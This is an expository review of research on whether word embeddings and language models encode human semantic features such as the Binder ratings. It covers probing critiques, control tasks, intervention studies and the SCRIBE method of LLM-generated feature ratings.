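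Most of this research concerns vision. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, propose similar tests with models trained on sounds or smells, to find out whether each sense adds anything to what language and images already provide. They also ask how much sensory information language already contains. If it contains a lot, it is hard to separate what people learn from words from what they learn through their senses.

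## Does accurate prediction show that an embedding encodes a feature?

A trained mapping can predict most Binder features from a word's embedding, but this does not settle whether the embedding encodes them. Chersoni and colleagues describe the usual reasoning: when a classifier succeeds at a task that targets some piece of information, researchers infer that the vectors it works from encode that information. For a feature such as Loud, the argument has these steps:

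1. A mapping trained on some words gets a high score when it predicts Loud ratings for new words.
2. It gets this score by telling loud things from quiet ones, which it could not do if it ignored the words.
3. It tells them apart using information about loudness, and not only about something that goes with loudness, such as being a musical instrument.
4. The embedding therefore encodes loudness.

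Even if all four hold, a language model that takes the embedding as input might not use the information.

### Real and made-up features

Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction is not Explanation*, tested this reasoning by training mappings to predict features that no embedding should encode. They used BERT's input embeddings, which give each token one vector of 768 numbers regardless of the surrounding sentence. They mapped these to the McRae and Buchanan production norms and to the Binder ratings, leaving out three Binder features with empty cells. Each time, they trained on nine tenths of the words and tested on the rest.

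Partial least squares and a small neural network gave similar results (0.74 and 0.71 for Binder). Both methods compress the embedding into a smaller set of numbers before predicting the features. The researchers used 25 for McRae, 80 for Buchanan and 20 for Binder.

The score for Binder was a Spearman correlation. For the production norms, the researchers took the ten features with the highest predicted values and calculated

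F1 = 2 × correct features / (10 + features listed for the word)

If people listed 13 features for a word and three of them were among the ten predictions, the score would be 6/23, or 0.26. The table shows the results for partial least squares.

| What the mapping predicted | McRae (F1) | Buchanan (F1) | Binder (ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real features, from BERT | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Real features, from the same real features | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
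| Shuffled features, from BERT | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Values based on word length, from BERT | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Random numbers, from BERT | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The second row gives an upper bound on the scores, because the input already contains everything the mapping has to predict. Even there, the McRae score is only 0.27. Herasimchyk and colleagues conclude that the method limits the scores too severely to show how much information the embeddings share with the norms.

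To shuffle the production norms, the researchers kept each word's number of features but chose the features at random. The mapping still did much better than with random numbers. In another test, they replaced only the broader categories in the McRae norms, so that a raven might be a fruit, a musical instrument and a building instead of a bird, an animal and a scavenger. The score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23.

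The most striking result came from nonsense values for the Binder words. For each word and feature, the researchers took the difference between the number of letters in the word and in the feature's name. "Dog" would get 1 for Pain and 10 for Communication. The mapping scored 0.71 on these values, almost as high as on the real ratings. (The paper's text gives 0.73, but its table lists that number as the ceiling.)

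### Similarity between words

Herasimchyk and colleagues conclude that the mapping recovers which words are similar, but not the individual features that make them similar. They base this on a different score, neighbourhood accuracy. For each word, they counted how many of the ten nearest neighbours of its real feature vector were also among the ten nearest neighbours of its predicted vector.

| What the mapping predicted | McRae | Buchanan | Binder |
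|---|---|---|---|
| Real features | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Values based on word length | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Shuffled features | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Random numbers | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.19 |

On this measure, the real Binder ratings score clearly higher than the word-length values, and shuffled features do no better than random numbers. The scores of 0.19 and 0.02 are also what guessing would give if the researchers looked for neighbours only among the test words. A tenth of the McRae set is about 54 words, so ten chosen at random from the other 53 would include the correct one 19% of the time. For a tenth of the much larger Buchanan set, the figure would be 2%. Buchanan's score of 0.18 is therefore about eight times chance, while McRae's higher score of 0.37 is only about twice chance.

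The researchers argue that two words can be close together in both spaces for different reasons. A raven and a robin are neighbours in the norms because people list feathers and flying for both. They could be neighbours in BERT because they occur in similar sentences, even if nothing in their vectors stands for feathers.

*LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, repeats these results and states the conclusion more strongly. It says that shuffled features scored nearly as well as real ones, but its own figures don't support this. Shuffled features scored 0.10 on McRae and 0.30 on Binder, while real ones scored 0.25 and 0.74.

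### High scores without looking at the word

Word-wise correlation, which compares the features of one word, can be high even when a mapping ignores the word. Suppose four features have average ratings of 5, 3, 2 and 1, and the mapping predicts these averages every time. If a word's true ratings are 5, 3, 1 and 2, only the last two features are in the wrong order, and the Spearman correlation is

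1 − (6 × 2) / (4 × 15) = 0.8

Feature-wise correlation avoids this problem. A mapping that predicts the same Loud rating for a trumpet and a pear can't rank words by loudness, so its correlation for Loud will be low.

Herasimchyk and colleagues do not state which correlation they used, but their description fits the word-wise one. They write that the correlation compares "feature rankings", and they suggest that the word-length values did well because so many features had equal ranks. The score of 0.30 for shuffled Binder ratings also fits, because Chersoni and colleagues' mapping from random vectors scored well above zero only on the word-wise measure.

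Word-wise correlation makes the nonsense values easy to predict, because much of their order depends on the features' names and not on the word:

| Word | Pain | Vision | Audition | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| horse | 1 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| elephant | 4 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

A mapping that always gave higher values to longer feature names would rank these four features perfectly for "dog" and almost perfectly for "horse". It would do badly only on long words such as "elephant", where the correlation is 0.2.

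The result for the shuffled production norms probably has a similar explanation. Since the researchers assigned the features at random, a new word's embedding can't help predict them, and the mapping can learn only which features are common. A score of 0.10 means about 1.2 correct features per word. If all 2,526 McRae features were equally common, ten guesses would find only about one correct feature in every 19 words. Some features must have stayed much more common than others after the shuffle, so a mapping could do fairly well by predicting the same ten for every word.

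Random categories also change only a few of each word's features, which helps explain their small effect. The McRae norms have about 13 features per word, and a raven loses three. The others, which would include properties such as having wings, are unchanged and as predictable as before. A score for the category features alone would show whether the mapping could no longer predict them.

These points weaken the critique for the Binder features. Chersoni and colleagues report feature-wise correlations as high as 0.77 even for static vectors, which a mapping that only predicted the average profile could not reach. Embeddings therefore help to rank words by individual features, though Herasimchyk and colleagues are still right that a word-wise correlation of 0.74 is not enough to show this.

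### Does BERT know how long a word is?

The nonsense values may also be partly predictable because BERT's embeddings contain information about word length. In *Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models on Surface Information of Tokens*, Hiraoka and Okazaki (2024) trained a small network to predict the number of letters in a token from its input embedding. The table shows the mean squared error and its square root, which is the typical size of the error, measured in letters.

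| Embedding | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 9.48 | 3.1 |
| GloVe | 4.43 | 2.1 |
| fastText | 2.18 | 1.5 |
| BERT (lower case) | 1.52 | 1.2 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.35 | 0.6 |

The comparison is rough because the models have different vocabularies, but the network could usually estimate a token's length from its BERT vector to within a letter or two. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026) suggests one reason. Short words are often common ones such as "of" and "the", while long words tend to be rarer and more specific in meaning. An embedding that reflects frequency and meaning will therefore carry some information about length.

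The neighbourhood scores suggest that Herasimchyk's mapping used information about word length in the embedding. All words with the same number of letters have identical nonsense vectors, so finding a word's neighbours means finding words of about the same length. The mapping did this better than chance (0.30 against 0.19). The experiment therefore doesn't clearly show that a mapping can predict something absent from the embedding, but it does show that a high score doesn't guarantee that the predicted values describe meaning.

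### What the ceiling measures

The ceiling for Binder is below 1 because the linear mapping has only 20 components, so it loses some detail when it compresses the 62 ratings. With 62 components, it could copy all the ratings exactly.

The same effect appears with random numbers. Herasimchyk and colleagues mapped random Binder values to themselves and got a score of 0.52, which they took as a sign that even random numbers have some learnable structure. A simpler explanation is that the mapping copied part of its input. Keeping 20 of 62 equally important directions would give a correlation of about √(20/62), or 0.57.

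For the production norms, more components would not solve the problem. In the McRae set, 67% of the features belong to only one concept each. When that concept is in the test set, the feature is absent from the training data, so the mapping cannot predict it, however good the input is. Increasing the number of components from 25 to 300 made the mapping from BERT overfit. Its score rose from 0.33 to 0.79 on training words but fell from 0.25 to 0.24 on test words.

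A score close to the ceiling could even count in favour of the embeddings, since BERT's vectors predicted the McRae features almost as well as the features predicted themselves. But the ceilings support the paper's narrower conclusion that BERT's higher score for Binder (0.74) than for McRae (0.25) doesn't show that it encodes Binder's features better.

### Control tasks

A mapping of this kind is one example of a probe, a small model that researchers train to predict some property from a vector. A powerful probe can memorise the right answer for each word, in which case its accuracy shows more about the probe than about the vectors. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same probe to predict it. "Dog" might be number 10 wherever it occurs, for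 no reason, so a probe can succeed only by memorising. They then calculated

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

In the main experiment, the real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech, using vectors from the contextual model ELMo.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
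| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network was barely more accurate than the linear probe on the real task, but far better at learning random labels. Selectivity can also change which vectors look best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to recognise individual words.

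*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that accuracy on a control task depends on the vectors as well as the probe, because the vectors affect how easy the labels are to memorise. Accuracy fell substantially when the probe used vectors from a model with random weights.

Memorising is less of a problem for feature mappings, because the test words are new. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, most words in the test sentences also occurred in training, so a probe that had memorised their labels could reuse them. Memorising that "trumpet" has a Loud rating of 5 does not directly give the rating for "piano". This is why Herasimchyk and colleagues' mapping scored only 0.01 on random numbers. By Hewitt and Liang's formula, its selectivity for the real Binder ratings would be 0.73.

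High selectivity does not establish that an embedding encodes a feature if another property predicts the same values. A mapping might predict Loud correctly for "piano" only because the word's vector resembles those of other instruments, and a control task with random labels would not detect this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property", which goes too far in such cases.

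### A baseline that knows only the category

Researchers can find out how much of a score comes from categories by comparing the mapping with a baseline that uses only each word's category. Here is an invented example with two categories.

| Word | Loud rating | Category average |
|---|---|---|
| trumpet | 6 | 5 |
| drum | 5 | 5 |
| flute | 4 | 5 |
| apple | 2 | 1 |
| pear | 1 | 1 |
| plum | 0 | 1 |

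The category averages correlate at 0.93 with the ratings, although they contain no information about which instrument is loudest. To test whether predictions contain that information, one can subtract the category average from each rating and each prediction, then correlate the remainders. The category-average baseline scores zero on this within-category test, as would a mapping that captured only the category.

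Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran this kind of test on a well-known result about language models. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark had found that a linear probe could predict the coordinates of places from the internal activity of Llama-2, which they took as evidence for the basic ingredients of a world model. Barenholtz repeated the analysis with almost 40,000 places and added a baseline that guessed the average position for each place's country. The results for latitude were:

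| Predictor | Variance explained | Correlation within countries |
|---|---|---|
| Country average | 96% | 0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 88% | 0.35 |
| GloVe | 47% | 0.06 |

Most of Llama-2's accuracy came from putting places in the right country. When Barenholtz left out a whole continent during training, every model's predictions for that continent were less accurate than guessing its average coordinates. A baseline that used only the century explained nearly all the variance in the years historical figures died, and no model ordered people well within a century.

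The words closest to eastern place names in GloVe included British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", while western place names were closer to the names of American universities. A probe can use such associations to estimate longitude without any map.

However, Llama-2's activity also contained information about where places lie within countries. Barenholtz removed the part of the activity that a linear mapping could predict from the country and trained a new probe on the rest. The new probe ordered places within countries better than the first had, with a correlation of 0.55 for latitude. The first probe had probably learned mainly to tell countries apart because that improved its score the most.

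Barenholtz found similar results for emotion, using short stories that conveyed one of 12 emotions without naming it. Averaging the static word vectors in each story identified the right emotion 41 to 51% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. A direction made only from the vectors for the emotion words identified it 28 to 33% of the time. This counts against treating a successful probe as proof that a language model has a concept of grief beyond word associations. The results are still consistent with the claim that static embeddings carry information about emotion, since these embeddings record word associations.

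For the Binder features, a within-category score would show whether a mapping can distinguish a trumpet from a flute, not just from a pear. Grand and colleagues' projection study ranked items within categories, and its results give some reason to expect that a mapping can do this, at least for features with clear opposites.

### When a probe and a model use different information

A probe may rely on coordinates that a language model does not use, even when both respond to the same feature. Suppose a vector's first coordinate is an object's loudness plus some noise, and its second coordinate is the same noise. A probe can predict loudness perfectly by subtracting the second coordinate from the first. A model might use only the first. Changing the second coordinate would then change the probe's prediction but not the model's behaviour.

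*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes experiments in which probes could predict a property from models' vectors even though the property was useless for the tasks the models were trained on.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested whether the features a probe relies on also affect a language model's output. It used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activity into features, then compared those with the largest weights in the probe to those that most affected the output. The two sets overlapped only weakly. Removing features that were in both sets changed the model's answers much more often than removing the same number of random features. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed the probe's reading but not the model's answers.

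The way researchers train a probe also matters. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that linear probes trained without regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weights small, can decode a feature accurately along a direction that has little effect on the network. The paper recommends choosing the size of the penalty by testing which probe direction best changes the network's behaviour, rather than by accuracy alone.

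### Moving a word along a feature direction

The most direct test of whether a model uses a feature is to change the feature and see how the model's output changes. A static vector has no behaviour by itself, so this test requires a program that takes the vector as input. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) tested the input embeddings of three Gemma 3 language models. They defined 28 directions from pairs of opposites, much as Grand and colleagues did. The positions of 301 words along these directions correlated with human ratings at 0.3 to 0.7.

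They then moved each word's vector a short distance along one direction and asked the model about another. For example, after they moved "winter" towards "beautiful", the model became more likely to associate it with "kind" than with "cruel". The size of this side effect was proportional to the cosine between the two directions. In the smallest model, it averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs.

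Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in the middle layers of Llama models. They changed a word's vector w by

w′ = w + 0.33 × |w| × f

where f is a direction of length 1. They did this only at the positions of the word itself, so the change could affect the answer only through the model's processing of the word. The effects were about ten times weaker in the model with 70 billion parameters than in the one with 3 billion, although both models' directions matched human ratings about equally well.

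These results show that a word's position along such directions affects a model's judgements about it. However, it is hard to attribute an effect to one named feature, because moving a word towards "beautiful" also moves it towards "kind", and people's ratings of the two are correlated. The same problem would affect overlapping Binder features such as Pleasant and Happy.

### Category membership

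Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, tested both whether categories can be decoded from certain directions and whether models use those same directions. In four language models, they looked for directions that represent membership in a category, such as being a primate or being part of France. To test decoding, they checked whether the directions identified the right category for a new item. To test use, they subtracted one category's direction from the item's vector and added another's. Replacing the France direction with the Germany direction in the vector for "Paris", for example, should make the model assign a higher probability to Paris being part of Germany.

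| Domain | Llama 3.2 3B: category identified | Llama 3.2 3B: answer changed | Qwen3 14B: category identified | Qwen3 14B: answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisms | 90% | 65% | 80% | 12% |
| People | 92% | 69% | 85% | 25% |
| Locations | 76% | 63% | 76% | 55% |
| Research topics | 69% | 14% | 58% | 12% |

In Qwen3 14B, the directions for organisms identified the right category 80% of the time but changed the answer only 12% of the time. Controls make it unlikely that the successful results were due to chance. When the researchers shuffled the correct answers, decoding accuracy fell below 2% in all four models. In Llama 3.1 8B, random directions of the same length changed the answer in about 0.1% of cases, compared with 56% for the real directions.

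A failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one. The model might use the information along a slightly different direction, or store copies of it elsewhere that the change does not reach. Some models may also be less affected by changes of any kind, which is how Kozlowski and Boutyline explain the weak effects in their largest model. Qwen3 14B's low scores therefore show that changes along these particular directions have little effect on its answers, but the model may still use information about what kind of organism something is.

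Language models also seem to rely on more than categories. In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) found that when models extend a new property from a category such as birds to a member such as sparrows, both the category and the similarity between the two concepts affect the inference.

### Single dimensions and animacy

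*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) intervened on the raw dimensions of four language models without training a probe. For each concept, it identified dimensions that tend to be positive or negative when the concept is present. Flipping these signs while the model was running made words for the concept less likely. Flipping random dimensions, or those of another concept, had no effect. The effect appeared only after about 200 to 500 flips, so no single dimension was responsible. The method could suppress a concept but not make the model produce it.

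Classifiers can easily predict animacy from static embeddings. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) gave four language models unfinished sentences that called for either a living or a non-living thing and traced which internal components affected the choice. The models' handling of animacy was partly localised, but no single set of components accounted for it across all the models and versions of the task. A linear mapping assigns a single direction to each feature, such as Human or Biomotion, but a language model may use the information in a more complex way.

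## Can brain-based features be extended to new words and to words in context?

Only 535 words have Binder ratings, too few to cover an ordinary page of text. Almost all of them have a single set of ratings for every context, so "fire" has the same profile in a kitchen as in a war. Some researchers train a feature mapping on the rated words and apply it to other words, or to single occurrences of a word. Others prompt a language model with Binder's questions and use its outputs as ratings.

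### Predicting features for unrated words

Turton, Vinson and Smith (2020), in *Extrapolating Binder Style Word Embeddings to New Words*, first compared ways to predict the ratings. They trained on 95% of the rated words and tested on the rest, repeating this for 100 random splits. They measured R², the share of the variance in people's ratings that the predictions explain. With GloVe vectors, ordinary linear regression averaged only 0.03, probably because it overfitted, while a neural network reached 0.61. Using Numberbatch vectors instead raised the network's score to 0.65. Numberbatch combines word2vec and GloVe, then moves words closer together if the ConceptNet database of facts links them, so part of its information comes from people's explicit knowledge rather than co-occurrence.

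The researchers then predicted all 65 features for the 39,707 entries in the Lancaster norms. Nobody had rated most of these words on Binder's features, so they checked whether the predicted features correlated with one another as they do in the human ratings. They listed each feature's correlations with all 65 features, once in Binder's data and once in the predictions for new words. The cosine between a list from Binder's data and a list from the predictions averaged 0.985 when both were for the same feature and 0.063 when they were for different features.

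This check is weak because the correlations between features would not change if the predicted profiles were shuffled among the words, so that "trumpet" had the values for "pear". A second check avoids this problem by comparing the predictions with people's Lancaster ratings of the same words. The pattern of correlations again resembled the one in Binder's original words, with an average cosine of 0.94. But a cosine does not depend on the overall size of the correlations, so it would still be 1 if every correlation were half as strong among the new words. The correlations were slightly weaker among the new words, which Turton and colleagues attribute to errors in the predictions.

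They also tested how well the predicted features match people's judgements of similarity. The table shows Spearman correlations.

| Test | Features predicted from Numberbatch | Numberbatch | GloVe | word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| SimLex-999 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Verb pairs | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

The predicted features beat word2vec and GloVe on two of the three tests, but the fairer comparison is with Numberbatch, which beat the predicted features on all three. Converting Numberbatch's 300 dimensions into 65 features loses information, much of it about association, which WordSim-353 measures. For example, people rate "law" and "lawyer" as closely related, but their predicted features are very different because "lawyer" has the profile of a person and "law" has very low scores for sight, sound and movement. That difference is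 useful to someone who wants to know what kind of thing each word names.

### Features for a word in a sentence

*Deriving Contextualised Semantic Features from BERT (and Other Transformer Model) Embeddings* (2020), by the same researchers, uses contextual vectors. Averaging each word's BERT vectors over 250 random sentences gave an R² of 0.68. Using ten sentences chosen by hand to match the sense that people had rated gave 0.73. For "arm", this meant keeping sentences about the limb and dropping those about weapons.

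To test context directly, the researchers used an older set of 774 property-object pairs, which people had rated for five senses. "Abrasive" scores 4.81 for touch when it describes sandpaper but only 2.37 when it describes lava. They fed each pair to BERT and trained a network to predict the ratings from BERT's vector for the property word. The average R² was 0.73. It fell to 0.61 when they averaged the word's vectors over its two objects, which removes the difference between abrasive sandpaper and abrasive lava. This suggests the vectors carry information about how an object changes the experience a word suggests, at least for five senses and two-word phrases.

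No ratings of all 65 features existed for words in context, so the researchers tested the predicted features indirectly, by using them to decide whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Accuracy was 67% with the predicted features and 68% with the original BERT vectors. The features also helped to diagnose mistakes. In one pair of sentences, "caught" referred to catching fire both times, but the mapping gave one occurrence high scores for Biomotion and Body, which would suit catching something by hand.

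### How grammar changes a noun's features

Chronis, Mahowald and Erk (2023), in *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions with Interpretable Contextual Embedding Spaces*, used feature mappings to study grammar. They collected up to 200 occurrences of each word, grouped its BERT vectors into five clusters, and trained mappings from the clusters to the Binder ratings and two sets of production norms. They then applied the mappings to single occurrences.

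They first looked at "fire". The features that most distinguished its use for destructive fires from its other uses were Unpleasant, Fearful, Sad, Consequential and Harm. For cooking fires, the features were Pleasant, Needs, Happy, Near and Temperature. The McRae norms, which cover only concrete nouns, did worse with compounds such as "fire brigade", where the most distinctive predicted features included having doors and being a bird.

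The first grammatical case Chronis and colleagues studied was the difference between "three beautiful days" and "a beautiful three days". Linguists think the second phrase treats the days as a single unit, much like a measurement. They compared the two forms in 1,000 constructed sentences, using features from the Buchanan norms. The features that rose most in the unusual form were "measure", "one", "green", "unit" and "grow". Three of the five fit the theory, but "green" and "grow" have no obvious explanation. In "an ugly five meals", "meals" scored 0.18 for "measure", compared with 0.05 in "five ugly meals".

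For the second case, they took 486 sentences and swapped the subject and object. "Finally a chambermaid stuck her head around the corner" became "Finally a head stuck her chambermaid around the corner". Nouns scored higher on Binder features such as Biomotion when they moved into subject position and lower when they moved out of it. This matches a 2006 experiment by Edward Kako, in which people read nonsense sentences such as "The rom mecked the zarg" and rated the subject as more animate than the object.

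The BERT result has another possible explanation. Words for people and animals are often subjects, so their BERT vectors probably contain traces of subject position. A mapping trained on these vectors could learn to associate these traces with Biomotion. It would then give any subject a higher Biomotion score, even if BERT doesn't represent it as more alive. Chronis and colleagues say they can't be certain which effects come from the language model and which from the mapping. They call their feature spaces "only semi-interpretable" at times, because they had to infer that "human", "child" and "animal" together indicated animacy.

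### Changes of meaning over time

Oda, Takamura and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interpretability of Lexical Semantic Change with Neurobiological Features*, applied the same idea to history. They trained a linear mapping from BERT to the Binder features and predicted the features of every occurrence of 8,570 words in American texts from the 1910s and the 2000s. The change in a word is

change = average features in the 2000s − average features in the 1910s

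"Plane" came to score higher on Motion, Audition and Path as aircraft replaced flat surfaces as its usual meaning. "Terrific", which once meant causing terror, came to score higher on Pleasant and Happy and lower on Harm, Unpleasant and Fearful. It had the largest positive shift of all the words. A cosine between the old and new vectors would show that the meaning of "terrific" had changed, but not that it had become positive.

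Some of the changes reflect what people write about more than what a word means. "Explorer" lost human features because later texts often mention Internet Explorer, a web browser. "Warming" gained on Caused and Consequential because of the phrase "global warming".

On a standard test that ranks 37 English words by how much their meaning has changed, the predicted features had a correlation of 0.667 with human judgements, compared with 0.645 for the original BERT vectors. The difference is small, and 0.667 was the best result among 12 versions of the method. The main benefit of the predicted features is therefore that they can be used to describe how each word's meaning changed, which BERT's own dimensions cannot.

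Even when features are readable, counts of how they change can mislead. Oda and colleagues found that about 75% of words had moved in a negative direction and only about half in a positive one, and concluded that words tend to get worse. But a word counted as moving in a negative direction if any of seven negative features increased, and in a positive direction if either of two positive features did. If each feature were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, 99% of words would have moved in a negative direction and 75% in a positive one. The features are not independent, but having more negative features still makes the measure more likely to record negative change.

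### Yes/no questions

In *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024) skipped the mapping and had language models answer yes-or-no questions about a text. Their method, QA-Emb, uses each question as a dimension, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. One question might be whether the text mentions time. Every dimension therefore has a label before any text gets a value.

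GPT-4 generated 674 questions, and two smaller models answered them for every ten-word stretch of the stories that three people had heard in a scanner. The answers predicted brain activity 26% better than an older set of 985 co-occurrence counts and 5% better than BERT, but 7% worse than the best embeddings from the Llama language models. In one participant, the answers to just 29 questions predicted activity better than all 985 counts. The question about physical settings had high weights in brain areas that respond to places. Another question was whether the sentence was grammatically complex, so the answers describe grammar as well as meaning.

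Even when a question is clear, a model's answers may not measure the property it names. Benara and colleagues tested the models on 54 other sets of texts, and the models were near chance at judging whether a text was about mathematics research. They answered yes for most texts, including texts from other quantitative fields such as chemistry. Someone reading the label would take a 1 to mean that the text was about mathematics, but it often meant only that the text contained numbers and notation.

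In *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience*, Singh, Antonello and colleagues (2025) reduced the method to 35 questions drawn from theories of how the brain processes language. This version, called QAEmb, became the main point of comparison for a system that uses Binder's list.

### SCRIBE

*SCRIBE* (Kolling, Moussa and colleagues, 2026) uses language models in place of Binder's raters. The models rate how strongly a word is associated with a short definition of each feature, on a scale from 0 to 6. For "bus" and Motion, they rate how strongly "bus" is associated with "showing a lot of visually observable movement". Four open models (two versions of Llama 3.1, plus Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B) rate each word separately, and SCRIBE averages their scores. To get ratings for a word in context, the researchers add a sentence containing it to the question, such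 as "The bus was parked at the station".

Without context, SCRIBE's average word-wise correlation with Binder's original ratings was 0.77, compared with 0.61 to 0.74 for the single models. Word-wise correlation is the more lenient measure, and Chersoni and colleagues got a slightly higher 0.82 by training a mapping from BERT. SCRIBE's mean squared error was 1.07, nearly twice the 0.57 of Oda and colleagues' linear mapping. A mapping learns from human ratings how people use the scale, whereas SCRIBE receives only the instructions. However, Binder's ratings have been public for years, so the language models may have been trained on some of them.

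### Human ratings in context

To test whether people's ratings also depend on context, Kolling and colleagues chose 54 features and six words for each, two with low Binder ratings, two with middling ones and two with high ones. For each word-feature pair, a language model wrote one sentence to weaken the association and another to strengthen it. For "dinner" and Social, the sentences were about eating alone at home and eating with friends at a restaurant. The researchers dropped one pair because of a faulty sentence, leaving 323. A total of 921 people gave 11,983 ratings, about 12 for each pair in each condition.

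| | Weakening sentence | No sentence | Strengthening sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human rating | 2.67 | 3.23 | 4.23 |
| Average SCRIBE rating | 1.58 | 2.18 | 3.54 |
| Agreement between single raters | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| SCRIBE's correlation with people | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Share of the human ceiling | 81% | 80% | 75% |

Context clearly affected people's ratings, and SCRIBE's average ratings shifted in the same direction, but by too much. The gap between the two kinds of sentence was 1.56 points for people and 1.96 for SCRIBE. SCRIBE's ratings were also about a point lower than people's, except with strengthening sentences, where they were 0.7 lower.

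Single raters agreed poorly, which lowers the noise ceiling. Kolling and colleagues estimated this ceiling from the agreement between single raters, r, for groups of eight:

ceiling = √( 8r / (1 + 7r) )

Without a sentence, r is 0.40 and the ceiling is 0.92. SCRIBE's correlation of 0.73 is about 80% of that ceiling. Binder's own ratings reached 84% on the same items, so SCRIBE agreed with the new raters almost as well as Binder's raters did. With a sentence, SCRIBE did about as well as the average of four or five raters. These percentages compare correlations; in terms of variance, SCRIBE accounted for about 56 to 66% of what a perfect model could explain.

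The correlations within each condition also compare different words and features, so a model can score well by predicting that buses move more than eggs, regardless of the sentence. A stricter test would check whether SCRIBE predicts how much a particular sentence changes a particular rating. The sentences were also easy because a language model wrote them with instructions to strengthen or weaken one feature. In the strengthening sentence for "thunder" and Angry, for example, the thunder made the speaker furious. The main result held when the researchers removed that model from the average, so it did not depend on a model judging its own sentences. Kolling and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to test SCRIBE on natural text.

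### Predicting brain activity during stories

Kolling and colleagues then used SCRIBE to predict fMRI scans of seven people listening to autobiographical stories. SCRIBE rated each content word using a ten-word window ending with that word. The researchers trained the brain model on nine stories and tested it on a tenth. The scores are correlations with brain activity, adjusted for noise in the scans.

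| Vectors | Whole-brain score |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, without context | 0.119 |
| QAEmb | 0.178 |
| SCRIBE, with context | 0.184 |
| SCRIBE and QAEmb together | 0.202 |
| Llama 2 7B, with context | 0.239 |

SCRIBE predicted brain activity significantly better with context than without it. With only the largest of the four models, context raised the score from 0.140 to 0.180. SCRIBE and QAEmb did about equally well across the brain, but SCRIBE did better in the angular gyrus, a region researchers associate with combining meanings. The two feature sets together predicted brain activity better than either alone, so each contains information the other lacks. A version of SCRIBE with 33 features scored 0.186, so SCRIBE's advantage did not come from its longer feature list.

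Contextual embeddings from Llama 2 predicted brain activity better than any of the readable vectors. Kolling and colleagues argue that SCRIBE is still more useful for studying meaning, because embeddings mix meaning with grammar and other properties of language, making it hard to tell why their predictions succeed. To test this, they measured how much of each model's success overlapped with that of simple grammatical features, such as parts of speech. SCRIBE's overlap was smaller than QAEmb's in the angular gyrus and the lateral temporal cortex, and smaller than Llama 2's in a frontal region that other studies have linked to grammar. The researchers have yet to rule out other alternatives to meaning, such as word frequency.

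Their other argument is that researchers could not use Binder's features to study natural speech without an automatic method, because human ratings require too many people. Rating 972 combinations of word, feature and context took more than 900 people. At the same rate, rating all 65 features for a 1,000-word story would take about 62,000.

### What remains interpretable and grounded?

SCRIBE's dimensions are still labelled, so a reader can look up the question behind a Motion score and, if they doubt the score, ask people the same question, as Kolling and colleagues did. The unlabelled dimensions of Llama 2 cannot be checked this way.

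The process that produces the score is much harder to inspect, because the models return a number without a reason. That number also depends on details that should not matter, such as an opening sentence in each question that tells the model it is an expert in rating words. Removing that sentence lowered SCRIBE's correlation with Binder's ratings from 0.77 to 0.70. Giving only the feature's name, without its definition, lowered the correlation to 0.60. Most other changes in wording made little difference. Averaging four models reduces errors specific to one model, but it can't remove errors that they share because they learned from similar text.

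Predictions from a feature mapping have a similar problem. A linear mapping's weights can be inspected, but they apply to unlabelled dimensions. As noted in the critique of feature mapping, an accurate prediction may also depend on something that is only correlated with the feature.

A language model's scores are also less directly linked to experience than Binder's data. A person who rates how far "bus" suggests movement has usually seen buses move, whereas a language model's answer depends on what people have written about buses, including reports of seeing them. This text can be enough to reproduce the rating, but the score is still a summary of text, even though neuroscientists chose the question. The feature mappings are closer to human judgement in one respect, because they are trained on people's ratings of 535 words, but they too rely on text for any other word.

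This matters most for features that are hard to learn from text. In Xu and colleagues' study, language models matched people least well on actions of the body, and SCRIBE could have similar weaknesses in single features despite its overall correlation of 0.77. Its four models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may do better. But even a newer model would base a high Pain score for an unrated word such as "covid" on what people have written about the illness. Only a survey could show whether people who have had it would give the same score.
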